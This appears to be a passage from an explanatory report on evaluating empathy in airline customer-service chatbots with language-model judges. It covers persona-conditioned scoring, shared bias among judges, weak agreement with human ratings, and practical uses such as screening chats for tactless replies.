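An evaluator can also tell the judge what a particular user wants, instead of using one standard for everyone. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated users. Each has a written persona covering past experiences, how readily the person accepts comfort and which kinds of support matter most. The judge receives the persona along with the conversation and records progress or setbacks on three needs: having someone understand the problem, having one's feelings accepted, and becoming able to act.

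A reply's score depends on how well its effect matches the user's needs. Suppose a traveller's need for comfort is 3 and their need for practical help is 4. Dividing each need by the length of the pair, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives weights of 0.6 for comfort and 0.8 for practical help. A reply that provides two units of comfort scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and one that provides two units of practical help scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. If the needs were reversed, with 4 for comfort and 3 for practical help, the scores would be 1.6 and 1.2. The scoring can therefore account for customers of the same airline wanting different things.

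Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping 251 replies unchanged and altering only the persona's needs and preferences. The score fell in 72.5 percent of cases, by an average of 1.22 points. The median fall was only 0.17, so a minority of large drops accounts for much of the average. All the replies had positive initial scores, and replies chosen for good scores tend to score a little lower the second time anyway. Still, changing the persona clearly affected the scores.

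The researchers also replaced 98 replies with gushing platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. Scores fell in 81.6 percent of cases, by 4.36 points on average. When they counted only the strength of a reply's effect, not its direction, the average score rose by 1.65. A judge that measures only the amount of empathy would probably overrate reply C in the same way.

These tests show that the judge uses the persona, but they don't show that a real person with those needs would agree with the judge. A persona's preferences are written down, while a real traveller may not know whether they want comfort until they receive it. A language model also predicts the simulated user's reactions. Zhang and colleagues had people stand in for the personas, but report this only as a supplementary pilot because its results may not generalise across personas.

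Simulated viewpoints can help show whether a system adapts at all. If the system writes the same paragraph of condolence to a persona who wants speed and one who wants to talk, the airline has found a problem without involving any customers. But the airline chose the personas, so the results can't show how many customers resemble each one.

An airline could check the method by asking real customers for their preferences before a chat and a rating afterwards. The judge would then predict each rating twice, once with the stated preferences and once without. If the preferences didn't improve the predictions, the simulated viewpoint would add detail but no information about customers.

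### When the judges agree with one another

Researchers often use judges from several companies to reduce the influence of any one model. Fu and colleagues used three, and their rankings for emotional appropriateness correlated at 0.88 on average. Yet the judges disagreed about whether giving GPT-4o mini a persistent emotional state made its behaviour more appropriate:

| Judge | Without emotional state | With emotional state |
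|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.46 | 5.06 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.98 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.71 | 7.14 |

High agreement on the overall order again left room for disagreement about a close comparison.

The more serious problem is that judges can agree because they make the same mistake. They may have learned from similar text, and they are usually following the same rubric. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of three things:

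score = emotional fit + shared bias + the judge's own error

Suppose a language model judge's score is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: emotional fit, with variance 1; a bias that all the judges share, such as a bias toward long condolences, with variance 3; and the judge's own error, with variance 1. Two judges' scores then correlate at (1 + 3) / 5 = 0.80, but each judge's scores correlate with emotional fit at only 1 / √5, or about 0.45. Averaging five judges cuts the variance of their own errors to 0.2 but doesn't reduce the shared bias, so the correlation with fit rises only to 1 / √4.2, or about 0.49. Without the shared bias, the average of five judges would correlate with fit at about 0.91.

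Huang and colleagues found a similar gap. Judges from five model families correlated with one another at between 0.47 and 0.63, and their combined score had a reliability of about 0.84. But on a collection of emotional support conversations, the judges correlated with human ratings at only about 0.40. A statistic that handles tied ratings better gave 0.15, which the researchers attribute partly to human ratings clustering near the top of the scale.

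Consistent scores from repeated runs of one judge are even weaker evidence. In the same study, scores from different judges varied about 15 times as much as repeated scores from one judge. A more precise rubric, which gave judges things to count, removed 85 percent of the disagreement among the stronger judges. This made the scores more reliable, but judges could count apologies just as consistently without measuring sympathy.

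Huang and colleagues argue that human ratings are too unstable to serve as the standard, since different people's ratings on such questions correlate at only about 0.45. They have a point, because at that level of agreement even a judge that reproduced the average opinion perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at only about √0.45, or 0.67. A correlation of 0.40 is therefore less poor than it would be if the highest achievable value were 1.

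But if five models all rate B above C, their ratings can't show that half the customers prefer C. Huang and colleagues say their checks don't replace a pilot study in which people use the same rubric.

### Where an airline could use a judge

The evidence best supports using language models to screen for clear failures. Suppose 200 of an airline's 10,000 monthly chats contain a tactless reply, and a model flags 500 chats, including 150 of those 200. Staff can then find three quarters of the problems by reading a twentieth of the chats. To learn about the 50 that the model missed, they also need to read a random sample of the other 9,500. The sample needs to be large, because 500 chats would contain only two or three of the missed failures. Since Gemini was poor at recognising dismissive replies, the airline should first test its model on known failures from its own chats.

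Language models are also suitable for judging large differences. An airline that has written twenty versions of a condolence can use a model to discard the obviously bad ones before paying people to compare the rest. It still needs people, preferably customers, to choose between the last two, such as B and C.

Monitoring a live system is a third reasonable use, provided that the airline keeps the judge and rubric the same. If the company behind the judge updates it, the scores may change even though the booking system hasn't. Re-scoring a fixed set of old chats after each update would reveal this. The airline should also track each quality separately, because an average can hide a large drop in one. GPT-5's large drop in advice restraint lowered the average over all nine qualities in the rubric by only 0.32.

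People also have to decide what the rubric should reward, and customers have to report how the conversation felt. Newer models will probably follow rubrics better than the ones in these studies, but like human observers, they can still mistake an annoyed customer's "ok thanks" for gratitude. Comparing the judge's scores with a short survey of randomly chosen customers about the same chats would show how often this happens.
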